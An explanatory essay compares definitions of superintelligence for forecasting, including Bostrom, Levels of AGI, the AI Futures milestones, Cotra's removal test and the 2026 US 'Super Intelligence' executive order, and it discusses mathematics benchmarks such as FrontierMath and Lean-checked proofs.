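# Defining superintelligence for forecasts and scenarios, and choosing the assumptions that go with it

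## What a working definition of superintelligence is for

Superintelligence, often shortened to ASI (artificial superintelligence), is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds human ability across virtually all domains. Writers roughly agree on that much, but they disagree about how greatly the system must exceed people, which people it must exceed, and what falls outside "virtually all". A working definition settles those points for one analysis, precisely enough that the people using it would agree on whether a given system qualifies. Anyone forecasting when superintelligence will arrive needs such a definition. So does anyone writing a scenario about the years afterward, because the computing power it requires, the people who direct it and the work it does all depend on what counts as superintelligence.

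### Good's machine and Bostrom's intellect

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave an early and influential definition of superintelligence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". For this process to start, the machine has to be better at designing machines than the best human designers. The argument doesn't depend on its other abilities, such as writing poetry or arguing in court.

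The definition most people now quote comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Erler and Müller, 2025, *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement*). He offered this definition tentatively. He left open how such an intellect would be built and whether it would have conscious experience, because he wanted to study its possible causes and effects. This openness is useful for forecasting, since a definition tied to one technical design becomes outdated when that design does.

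Bostrom then described three forms. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. His example is an emulated brain that runs ten thousand times faster than a biological one and could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, organised so that the whole vastly outperforms any existing mind or organisation across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as humans are smarter than other animals. These forms could arrive separately. For example, a company running a million copies of an AI that is only as good as a competent engineer might have a collective superintelligence, even though no single copy would be superintelligent.

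Bostrom also allowed for superintelligence within a single domain. Erler and Müller cite two existing examples, Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and AlphaZero, Google's program for Go, chess and shogi. Both are far better than any person at their games but can do almost nothing else, so they don't meet the general definition.

### AGI, takeoff and effective compute

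Almost every forecast also uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks. Some sources take "human-level" to mean the ability of a median person and others that of an expert, and progress from one to the other could take years.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from about human level to superintelligence, though some forecasters measure it from when AI automates AI research. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. The length of a takeoff depends on how its start and end are defined, so a more demanding definition of superintelligence makes the takeoff longer even if the technology develops in the same way.

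Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Suppose a developer has ten times the computing power it had two years ago, and its algorithms now need a third of the computation to reach the same performance. Its effective compute has grown thirtyfold. Forecasters can use this measure to put chip purchases and research advances on one scale.

### Forecasts, scenarios and recommendations

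A forecast is a probability, or a distribution over dates, for a stated event. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports forecasts from 2,778 researchers surveyed in late 2023. Assuming that science continued without disruption, their combined answers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047. For machines being able to fully automate every human occupation, the 50% date was 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, though one would expect the events to fall fairly close together. The dates are now old evidence about AI, but the gap still shows how much a forecast can depend on the wording of the event.

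A scenario is a detailed account of one possible future under stated assumptions, and it need not describe the likeliest one. *AI 2027* (2025), for example, follows automated AI research to superintelligence within a few years, though its authors' median forecasts were somewhat later than the dates in the story. Someone who objects that a scenario probably won't happen is therefore treating it as a forecast. Better objections are that its steps don't follow from its assumptions, or that nobody should hold those assumptions.

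A recommendation is advice about what to do. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Like advice to buy fire insurance, such advice can be sound even if the event is unlikely. A forecaster needs a definition that can be used to recognise superintelligence once it exists, but a regulator enforcing a prohibition has to recognise a project that is heading there, so the regulator's threshold must be set some way below superintelligence.

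### Where Bostrom's wording is too loose

Suppose one forecaster gives a 60% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2032 and another gives 10%. (Both figures are invented.) The first means a system that clearly outdoes the median professional at nearly all desk work, while the second means one that outdoes the best research organisations in the world. Each might give the other's answer if they used the other's definition, in which case they don't disagree about AI.

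Bostrom's sentence permits both readings because it leaves three quantities open:

- The comparison class is the set of people the system has to beat. "Humans" could mean the median adult, the median professional, the best living individual in each field, or a large organisation of experts.
- The margin is how far the system must beat them. "Greatly" could refer to speed, to cost, to error rates or to the difficulty of the problems it solves, and it carries no number on any of these.
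- The breadth is the range of tasks over which the margin must hold. "Virtually all" might tolerate one failure in twenty or one in a thousand, and "of interest" depends on who is interested. The word "cognitive" adds a further doubt about surgery, laboratory work and anything else that needs hands.

Good's older wording is more precise in two ways. It compares the machine with the cleverest person at each activity, and it covers all activities. It is vague only about how far the machine must surpass that person. However, a machine would not qualify if it failed to surpass every person at even one activity, which is probably stricter than most forecasters want.

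None of this was much of a defect in Bostrom's book, because he was largely reasoning about an intellect so far ahead of humans that it would qualify under any reading. But a forecast is about when AI crosses the boundary, and that date depends on the reading. If AI improves unevenly, passing human level in mathematics well before it can run a wet laboratory, the dates under different readings could be years apart.

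### Definitions for building, studying and regulating

The looseness comes more from the purpose of the definitions than from careless drafting. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, covers 101 definitions across 69 terms for advanced AI without choosing a best one. It groups the reasons for wanting a definition into three categories.

Researchers who build AI need to agree on what belongs to their field and what its long-range goal is (the technological purpose). People who study AI's effects on the world need terms that cover those effects and inputs such as computing power, data and labour (the sociotechnical purpose). Regulators need to specify what a law covers (the regulatory purpose), and in practice, according to the review, a definition based on capabilities or social impacts usually serves them better than one based on technique.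 Even definitions that look neutral have consequences. The review cites work by Murdick and others, who found that the definition of "AI research" affects which metrics analysts use to compare countries, and so which country seems to be ahead.

Forecasting combines elements of the second and third purposes. A forecaster usually cares about superintelligence because of its effects but, like a legislator, has to write a criterion that a stranger could apply years later. Forecasters are therefore prone to a mistake typical of legislators, which the review calls "governance misspecification": a law uses a measurable proxy for its real concern, and over time the proxy stops tracking that concern. In the 1990s, US export controls set the threshold for a "high-performance computer" at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary hardware kept overtaking it, and officials had to update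 the figure six times within a decade. Similarly, a forecaster who defines superintelligence by a benchmark score may see that score reached before anything resembling superintelligence exists.

### The US government's "super intelligence"

Since September 2026 the term has also had a different official meaning in the United States. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake" and proposed "superintelligence" instead, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described this as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. A week after the speech, Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence"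 and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their non-statutory documents, as far as the law permits.

Section 3(a) of the order defines the new terms to cover whatever federal law already counts as artificial intelligence, according to the full text reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. That law, in U.S. Code's *Definitions*, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people. It doesn't compare these systems with humans, so it lacks a comparison class, margin or breadth. A program that recommends films would seem to qualify. In the literature review's terms, this is an extending definition, one that stretches a word past its ordinary meaning. Business Today overlooked Section 3(a) when it wrote that the administration had yet to define the term,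 but its claim is partly fair because the order doesn't distinguish super intelligence from ordinary AI.

A narrower definition may follow. Section 3(b) of the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose legislative language reflecting the capabilities described in the order's opening section. That section lists capabilities such as amplifying human ingenuity but sets no threshold for them. No proposal appears to have been made public by 3 December, and the order doesn't specify whether one will be. Arnold & Porter's briefing *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that, in any case, only Congress could change the statutory definition.

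Other official uses have not filled the gap so far:

- Six technology companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy; Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) treats both as measures about AI in general. The accord's controls apply to companies with "frontier models", as Arnold & Porter quote it.
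- The National Institute of Standards and Technology has put a new title on an old web page. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is its topic page on AI and still lists the AI Risk Management Framework.
- Trump said in late November that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would make the term mandatory, though neither the commission nor the White House immediately gave details, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). On 3 December the SEC's chief accountant published a statement on the "responsible use of super intelligence" in financial reporting. The announcement, as Newsroom America's *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) relays it, gave a title and no details, and so no sign of a definition.

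On 23 September Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States wholly opposed any effort to build "a globalist scheme of control for superintelligence", MeriTalk reported. If he meant the word in Bostrom's sense, he was refusing to join international limits on machines that greatly exceed human ability, but in the administration's sense he was rejecting global governance of any AI, including chatbots. He almost certainly meant the second, because he went on to speak of nations that "adopt superintelligence" and of harmful uses that existing law can address. Spelling does not show which sense is meant, since MeriTalk prints his term as one word and the order prints it as two. An analyst who counts official mentions of superintelligence as evidence that governments expect it soon will now count many press releases about ordinary software.

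### The choices, in order

Neither Bostrom's definition nor the official one is complete enough to use as written, so an analyst has to make the missing choices, preferably in an order that avoids revisiting earlier ones.

1. Decide whether the product is a forecast, a scenario or a recommendation, and say so.
2. Choose the comparison class and the margin together, since "slightly better than the best organisation" may be a higher bar than "vastly better than the median professional".
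3. Set the breadth, including what the system must be able to do in reasoning, science, simulation and robotics, and how many failures it may have.
4. For a forecast, write the resolution criteria, the rules by which somebody else will decide whether the event has happened. Bills and draft treaties face a similar drafting problem.
5. State the assumptions about compute and automated research, then about control, then about deployment. These come after the definition because they depend on it: matching one professional might take a single running copy of a model, and matching a large organisation might take many thousands.
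6. Change the assumptions, and the definition with them, to find out which ones move the result. If a small change in the margin shifts the date by ten years, the margin belongs in the same sentence as the date.

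## Choosing what the system must outperform, and by how much

Published definitions of superintelligence differ most in what the system must outperform. Some compare it with the best individual at each task, others with a team or an entire research field. A few either make no comparison with people or measure how much output would fall if the people left. The sensible margin depends on which comparison is used.

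### Every individual

The simplest bar is the best person at each task. The Google DeepMind paper "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates AI systems on performance, or how well they do compared with people, and generality, or the range of tasks on which they perform that well. A general system at Level 2 ("Competent") does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks. Level 3 ("Expert") requires the 90th percentile and Level 4 ("Exceptional", formerly "Virtuoso") the 99th. Level 5 ("Superhuman") requires outperforming all humans, according to the summary in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025). The percentiles cover only adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate people.

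This bar has two practical advantages. It compares the system with real people, and it depends on what the system can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, so a slow regulator can't delay the date when the bar is met.

Level 5 is a low bar for superintelligence, though. It requires no margin, so a system that only slightly outperforms the world's best person at each task qualifies, whereas Bostrom's definition requires it to "greatly" exceed human performance. "Most" tasks could also mean 51 in 100, with no minimum on the other 49. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the scheme having only two levels of breadth, narrow and general. They propose five, graded by the number and variety of tasks a system masters.

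The percentile is also hard to measure. If a system beats all 200 professionals in a random sample, about 1.5% of the profession could still be better than the system, which is 15,000 people in a profession of a million. Establishing Level 5 therefore requires finding the best people and testing them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the Levels framework, acknowledges that existing benchmarks lack robust comparisons with human performance.

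### Twice the best person's lead

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model from the group behind *AI 2027*, puts the missing margin back. It tracks a ladder of milestones, and these four come after the automation of coding:

- A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) can fully automate AI research. It matches the top human researcher in "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results.
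- A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is ahead of the top researcher at the company by twice the distance between that researcher and the median one.
- A top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the leading human experts on almost every cognitive task.
- An ASI leads the best humans by a gap "2x greater" than their own lead over the median professional, again on almost every cognitive task.

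We can illustrate what the last item requires by placing the median professional at 0 on a number line and the best human at 4 standard deviations. The 4 is invented, although on a bell curve it would be about the best person in 32,000.

```
0               4                               12              16
|---------------|-------------------------------|---------------|
median          best                            ASI, if gap     ASI, if gap
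professional    human                           is 2 x 4        is 4 + 2 x 4
```

Most readers will take "2x greater" to mean twice as great. The gap is then 8 and ASI sits at 12. A literal reader could take it to mean greater by twice the original amount, which makes the gap 12 and puts ASI at 16. The project's footnotes settle the matter in favour of 12. For the SIAR they give a formula, in which $s$ is the number of standard deviations above the median:

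$$s_{\text{SIAR}} - s_{\text{top}} = 2 \times (s_{\text{top}} - s_{\text{median}})$$

The footnote on ASI uses the same proportion. Anyone borrowing the definition should copy the formula and leave the phrase behind.

Standard deviations can express a large margin over the best person even when raw scores have a maximum. If, in a hypothetical case, the median tax adviser gets 90% of returns right and the best gets 99%, a system that beat the best by twice that gap would have to get 117% right. The AI Futures Project instead asks what percentile the AI would occupy among people, imagining an unlimited sample drawn from parallel Earths, and converts that percentile into standard deviations.

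This only partly works. On a bell curve, about one person in 6 × 10³² is 12 standard deviations above the median, so nobody can say what that person's work would look like. Some tasks also still have a ceiling. If one adviser in a thousand would get every return right, a flawless AI ties with those advisers at about 3.1 standard deviations and can never reach 12. An analyst has to exclude such tasks or let speed and cost count towards the lead.

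The bar also rises with the size of the profession. If the best person is one in a thousand, they are 3.1 standard deviations above the median and ASI is at about 9.3. If they are one in a million, those figures rise to 4.8 and about 14.3. The project therefore redefined the "median professional" as the median person if everyone who took the SATs, the American college admission tests, had trained professionally for the task. This makes the bar consistent across professions, but it relies on another population that nobody can observe.

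The breadth requirement is the most usable part of the TED-AI definition. Given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, the system must be able to automate 95% of the jobs that people in the United States do remotely. It needn't do them all at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them using half of the country's AI computing power. This is much stricter than requiring it to do "most tasks", because a single task that the system can't do may prevent a job from being automated.

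### Teams of experts

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) ranks systems from fixed automation (AAI-0) through "full AGI" (AAI-4) to superintelligence (AAI-5). At the top level, it compares the system with vetted teams of experts whom an examiner could actually assemble, or with the best existing automated system, on the same tasks and under the same limits on cost and equipment.

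The tasks come in families, such as a family of software repairs. For each family $F$ containing $n$ tasks, the margin is

$$m(F) = \frac{q_A(F) - q_H(F)}{\sigma_\Delta(F)}, \qquad \sigma_\Delta(F) = \frac{\text{sd of the task-by-task differences}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $q_A$ is the system's average quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and $q_H$ is the experts' average. The system wins a family if $m$ reaches a threshold the examiner publishes beforehand; Chojecki suggests 2. Coverage, written $\Gamma$, is the share of families won and must be at least 0.95, or 38 of 40 families. But the same condition also requires a win in every family, which would make coverage 100%. Chojecki acknowledges this and keeps the 0.95 "as a reminder", so a user has to choose between the two requirements.

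The formula measures how sure the examiner can be that the system is ahead, not how far ahead it is. Suppose that the experts average 0.80, the system averages 0.81 and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.10 (all invented figures). With 100 tasks in the family, $m$ is 0.01 divided by 0.01, or 1, and the system fails. With 400 tasks, $m$ is 2 and the system passes. With 10,000 tasks, $m$ is 10, although the system is still only 0.01 better than the experts. The remedy is to require a minimum difference in quality as well, say 0.10, and to keep $m$ as a check against luck.

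AAI-5 also has conditions that have little to do with outperforming anyone today. The system must keep acquiring new tools and revising itself, and in most families its self-improvement must not be slowing. A system that outclassed every expert team but had stopped changing would not qualify as AAI-5. These conditions might suit a scenario about runaway self-improvement, but they would give a date that is too late to a forecaster who only wants to know when AI surpasses experts.

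Chojecki also offers a proof that a system at AAI-3, which already improves itself in several domains, will reach AAI-5 in finite time. I give the proof little weight as evidence in forecasting because it assumes that every margin keeps growing at some minimum rate until it crosses the threshold.

### A whole research field

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets a much higher bar. It uses AGI for a system at Morris's Competent level. An ASI must outperform large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The report's example of such a collective is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and culture of 2010. The system must reliably outperform them in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

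Over a decade, 20,000 experts would put 200,000 person-years into one problem, and 50,000 would put in half a million. At ten times the speed, the system has one year to beat the 20,000 experts' decade of work. Hiring 200,000 people for one year would not be equivalent, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. For the same reason, running more copies of the system may not be enough to meet the bar.

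In this definition, a collective's performance is the best result that any well-coordinated group drawn from the whole human population could achieve, even if that result would come from one person. Ten thousand contributors would be a hindrance in writing a poem, for example. The definition is just as flexible about the system, so one ASI may consist of millions of copies working in parallel.

Genewein and colleagues fix the group's technology at 2010 so that the standard doesn't rise over time. People become more capable as their tools improve, so a system that beats the experts of 2026 might lose to the experts of 2036, who have better AI to help them. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and giving it the task, and then no system could ever qualify. The 2010 date is meant to rule this out, since they judge that the group could not build an ASI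 from that technology within its ten years, and nobody built one in the actual decade after 2010.

But freezing the human baseline makes the test easier every year. By 2040 the imagined experts will be thirty years out of date, while the system will have read everything published since, so it could win some contests by knowing a result someone else discovered in 2025. An analyst who wants to know whether AI outperforms the organisations of 2040 needs a different baseline, perhaps organisations of that year working without AI.

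The speed requirement also needs qualifying. Genewein and colleagues themselves list real time among the fundamental limits on any ASI, because experiments that can't be simulated precisely enough run at the pace of the physical world. If a drug trial must follow its patients for five years, an ASI can't finish it in six months. The definition can either exclude such tasks from "virtually all" or apply the factor of ten only to the thinking. The second is probably better, since excluding slow experiments would remove much of medicine.

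### Scales without people

Genewein and colleagues don't try to locate the thresholds for AGI and ASI exactly. They justify this with a measure on which intelligence is a continuum. It comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which defines intelligence informally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formal version is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

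The symbols have these meanings:

- $\pi$ is the agent: any rule that takes the history so far and chooses the next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, such as a game of chess or a bet on two coin tosses. It determines how likely each observation and reward is, given what has happened so far, and the rewards define the goal.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
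- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

A toy example with two environments shows how the weights affect scores. The simple environment takes 3 bits to describe and has weight 1/8, while the complex one takes 5 bits and has weight 1/32. A generalist that earns 0.8 in the simple environment and 0 in the complex one scores 0.1. A specialist that earns a perfect 1 in the complex environment and 0 in the simple one scores about 0.03. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a crude program that only records which actions have earned rewards. They rank agents with longer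 memories or some ability to plan ahead higher still.

AIXI is at the top of the scale. It is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, gives simpler ones more weight and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Genewein and colleagues call this endpoint Universal AI. No agent can achieve a higher average reward over all the environments, though others may do better in particular ones. AGI and ASI would be lower on the same scale.

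The score appeals to analysts because one number covers both margin and breadth, and it doesn't shift when people get better tools. But nobody can calculate it. Finding the shortest program that describes an environment means ruling out all the shorter ones, and some of those run forever, with no general method for telling which. AIXI is incomputable for the same reason. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) says that the score is only asymptotically computable and that building a practical test from it is therefore not straightforward.

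Even a calculable score would leave the threshold open, since the formula doesn't specify where human experts fall. The weights are also contestable because they depend on complexity, which varies with the programming language used to measure it. The variation is at most a constant number of bits, which theorists usually ignore, but 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, to justify the definition. The dispute matters in practice because running a hospital takes a very long program to describe and so gets almost no weight. Genewein and colleagues suggest restricting the sum to tasks of current and future human interest, but that brings back the vagueness of Bostrom's "domains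 of interest".

Hector Zenil of King's College London has built a test that also doesn't measure systems against humans, and people can run this one. In *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (Nautilus, 2026), he describes a superintelligence as a system that is flawless at abstracting the key features of data and then predicting whatever can be predicted. He treats compression as the central skill, since a scientific theory is a short description of many observations. The standard is perfection, so one mistake disqualifies a system, and humans can't qualify by definition.

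Zenil's team found that newer language models did worse on the test than their predecessors. He concludes that developers are tuning their models to human-centred tests. Yet in the same period, AI systems began solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades. In the interview, Zenil replies that those systems are no longer pure language models, because their makers have connected them to symbolic software. He may well be right, but a forecaster who cares about AI's effects on the world would then want to measure the combined system.

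### Taking the people away

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote an influential 2020 forecast of AI based on the computing needs of the human brain, proposes a different kind of test on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She asks what would happen to a sector's output if all the people in it stopped working. In farming it would fall to zero, because tractors don't drive themselves out to plough, even though modern yields would also collapse without the machines. Her three thresholds are:

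- Adequacy: without people, the machines can produce at least something.
- Parity: removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people would.
- Supremacy: output would rise if the people left.

Chess has reached supremacy, since a human partner adds only delay and expense to a chess program. Consider a hypothetical AI laboratory that makes 100 units of progress a year. If it would make 5 without its people, its AI is adequate. If it would make 70 without its people and 20 without its AI, it is past parity, since losing its people would reduce progress by 30 units and losing its AI would reduce it by 80. These losses needn't add up to 100, because people and machines make each other more productive. If the laboratory would make 103 units without its people, it has reached supremacy.

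Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production (the chip factories, power plants and other industry that AI depends on), which gives six milestones. She had earlier defined full automation of AI research as the point where dismissing the leading company's technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%. That point is a little beyond parity, and she calls the 25% figure arbitrary. When forecasts put a milestone only a few years away, she writes, changing its definition can easily double or triple the median time to reach it.

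The removal test detects a weakness that task-by-task comparisons miss. An AI may beat the best person at 95 of a sector's 100 tasks and still produce nothing alone if the other five are indispensable. Supremacy also requires more than outperforming every person at a job, because an AI that does so may still do better with a human colleague who catches different mistakes.

However, the test is nearly impossible to run. Cotra points out that nobody would hand research over to AI as soon as it became barely adequate, so AI could cross that threshold unnoticed. The result can also depend on law as much as on the AI's ability. If only a doctor may sign a prescription, removing the doctors stops all prescriptions, however good the AI is. Anyone using the test should stipulate that the AI inherits people's legal powers along with their work.

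Genewein and colleagues considered and rejected a similar definition, which they call "human obsolescence". Under it, a system would be an ASI if it performed virtually the same alone as with the help of a large group of humans. One reason they rejected it was that people who amplify their abilities with AI might keep contributing far into superintelligence, which could raise the bar a great deal. The other was that the name is misleading, because even if people had no thinking left to add, they would still have to direct the system towards results that people find worthwhile.

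Cotra's supremacy largely avoids the second problem. The contests she has in mind have outcomes, such as generating energy or sending something into space, that one could explain to an alien, who could then judge whether they had happened. The alien could not judge the quality of a novel or a constitution this way, so a scenario in which AI takes over writing them needs another test.

### One system, nine verdicts

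Consider an invented system with the following record:

- It beats the best living individual in 38 of 40 families of non-physical tasks and is about as good as the median professional in the other two.
- In the same 38 families it beats teams of specialists by 0.02 on the quality scale, over 400 tasks each, with a standard deviation of 0.10.
- It could do 95% of American remote jobs as well as top experts do, within the limit on computing power.
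- It typically stands 7 standard deviations above the median professional, where the best human stands at 4.
- Its copies can do in a month what 500 experts do in a year, but they lose coherence on much larger projects.
- At the company that built it, AI research would slow by 10% without the people and by 80% without the system.
- It doesn't revise itself or look for new tools, and it sometimes makes mistakes.

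| Definition | Opponent | Margin | Breadth | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AGI (Level 5) | Every individual | Any lead | Most non-physical tasks | Yes |
| TED-AI | Top experts | A tie is enough | 95% of US remote jobs | Yes |
| ASI by doubled gap | Best humans | Twice their lead over the median | 95% of US remote jobs | No: 7, needs 12 |
| AAI-5 | Expert teams | Two standard errors | 95% of families, or all | No: wins 95% but doesn't revise itself |
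| ASI against a research field | Tens of thousands of experts for ten years | Better, and ten times faster | Virtually all tasks | No: loses coherence |
| Universal intelligence | None | No threshold | All computable environments | None possible |
| Flawless abstraction | None | Perfection | Abstraction and prediction | No: makes mistakes |
| Supremacy | Itself with people | Output rises without them | One sector, here AI research | No: past parity |
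| Human obsolescence | Itself with many people | Virtually no difference | General intelligence | No: people still help |

The system qualifies only under definitions that require it to match individuals or beat them by any margin. Its margin under AAI-5 is 4, twice what Chojecki suggests, although its lead over the specialists is tiny. Whether it counts as a superhuman AI researcher depends on which of the project's descriptions is used. The detailed wording requires taste equal to the best researcher's, which a system at 7 would have. The summary describes an AI "making all human researchers obsolete", which this system does not do, because research would slow by a tenth without them.

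An improving system wouldn't clear the bars it now fails in any fixed order. If the company left its quality at 7 but taught ten million copies to coordinate on long projects, it might beat the research field and never come near the doubled gap. A system at 13 that was too expensive to run more than a few hundred copies might clear the doubled gap but still be unable to do 200,000 person-years of work in a year. The first would be what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence, and the second quality superintelligence. The research-field bar better fits a scenario about how fast science or an economy could grow, since that depends on the combined output of all the copies. The doubled gap is better for an argument about whether people could understand the system or catch it out, because the quality of each judgement matters more there.

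## Setting a threshold for reasoning, science, simulation and robotics

Whichever opponent a definition names, the system has to beat it over a range of tasks, and AI improves faster at some of those tasks than at others. Researchers call this uneven profile "jagged". According to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, in 2023 OpenAI's top model scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section of the SAT, while AI tools were still notoriously bad at counting the r's in "strawberry". Genewein and colleagues point out that a universal measure of intelligence could rise smoothly with computing power while a real system's results on particular tasks stayed jagged. A forecaster therefore needs a threshold for each domain and a rule for combining them.

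### Reasoning

Superhuman reasoning would mean reliably reaching correct conclusions on problems that the comparison class cannot solve. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where people can check the conclusions.

FrontierMath Tier 4 began as 50 research-level problems that professional mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, a research institute. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the problems can take experts weeks, and the record in late 2025 was 13%, set by GPT-5 Pro. GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% for the company's new flagship. That score isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones because Epoch AI had corrected the problem set in June, reducing it to 43 problems, but the test can no longer separate the best systems.

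OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and has the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 that Epoch AI used for scoring before the correction. This access could have raised its model's score, but the results in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* don't settle whether it did. On Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. On the lower tiers, the model did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, solving 52% of them and 42% of the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant.

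A more serious weakness is that Tier 4 marks final answers, and a system can reach a correct answer by poor reasoning. The mathematician Jay Pantone found that models had solved two of his problems with numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Another problem writer thought models failed on his problem because they made a plausible assumption and never tried to prove it. A model that did the same on a problem where the assumption was true would be marked correct.

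Epoch AI's newer test requires proofs. Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician, left behind many hundreds of problems, of which 652 were still unsolved in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, selected 68 that he thought especially interesting and difficult. A system must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. It gets one attempt per problem, with 72 hours and $300 of computing. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and four other leading models solved none.

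So the same model scored 98% on one set of research-level problems and 3% on another, within days. Part of the gap comes from having to write the proofs in Lean, which can be a huge job. After an OpenAI model settled an Erdős problem about distances between points, its written proof took 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. The budget also affects the score. When Epoch AI spent more and tried repeatedly, Astra solved five of the problems, for over $220,000 in all. But it solved two of those five on every attempt, and it failed on most of the other 63 two to five times each. Even within pure mathematics, a system seems able to solve some problems reliably while being far from solving others.

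A set of open problems is also unfair to people. Bloom could only choose problems that nobody had solved, so the human score started at zero, and a system that solved even one had beaten the whole profession on that problem. The set leaves out the problems that mathematicians can solve and AI can't. A fairer contest would give new problems to the system and to teams of specialists at the same time.

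By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions from one source or another, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many came from OpenAI's release on 6 October of 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of results, all produced by an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. The model received about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. If each group answers one problem, the model made publishable progress on roughly 9% of them. That is a very high rate for open problems, but it is far below the threshold in a definition that requires success on 95% of tasks.

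### Whether the proofs are right

Lean settles less than people tend to assume. Three things have to hold before a machine-checked paper is sound:

- The formal statement must express the problem that mathematicians care about.
- Lean must accept the proof of that statement.
- The written paper must make the same argument as the code.

Lean guarantees only the second. OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, fails the third. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and finds places where the paper claims more than the code proves, including an estimate in one of its lemmas. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the comparison, still thinks the code reflects a real solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models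 may have found two distinct proofs.

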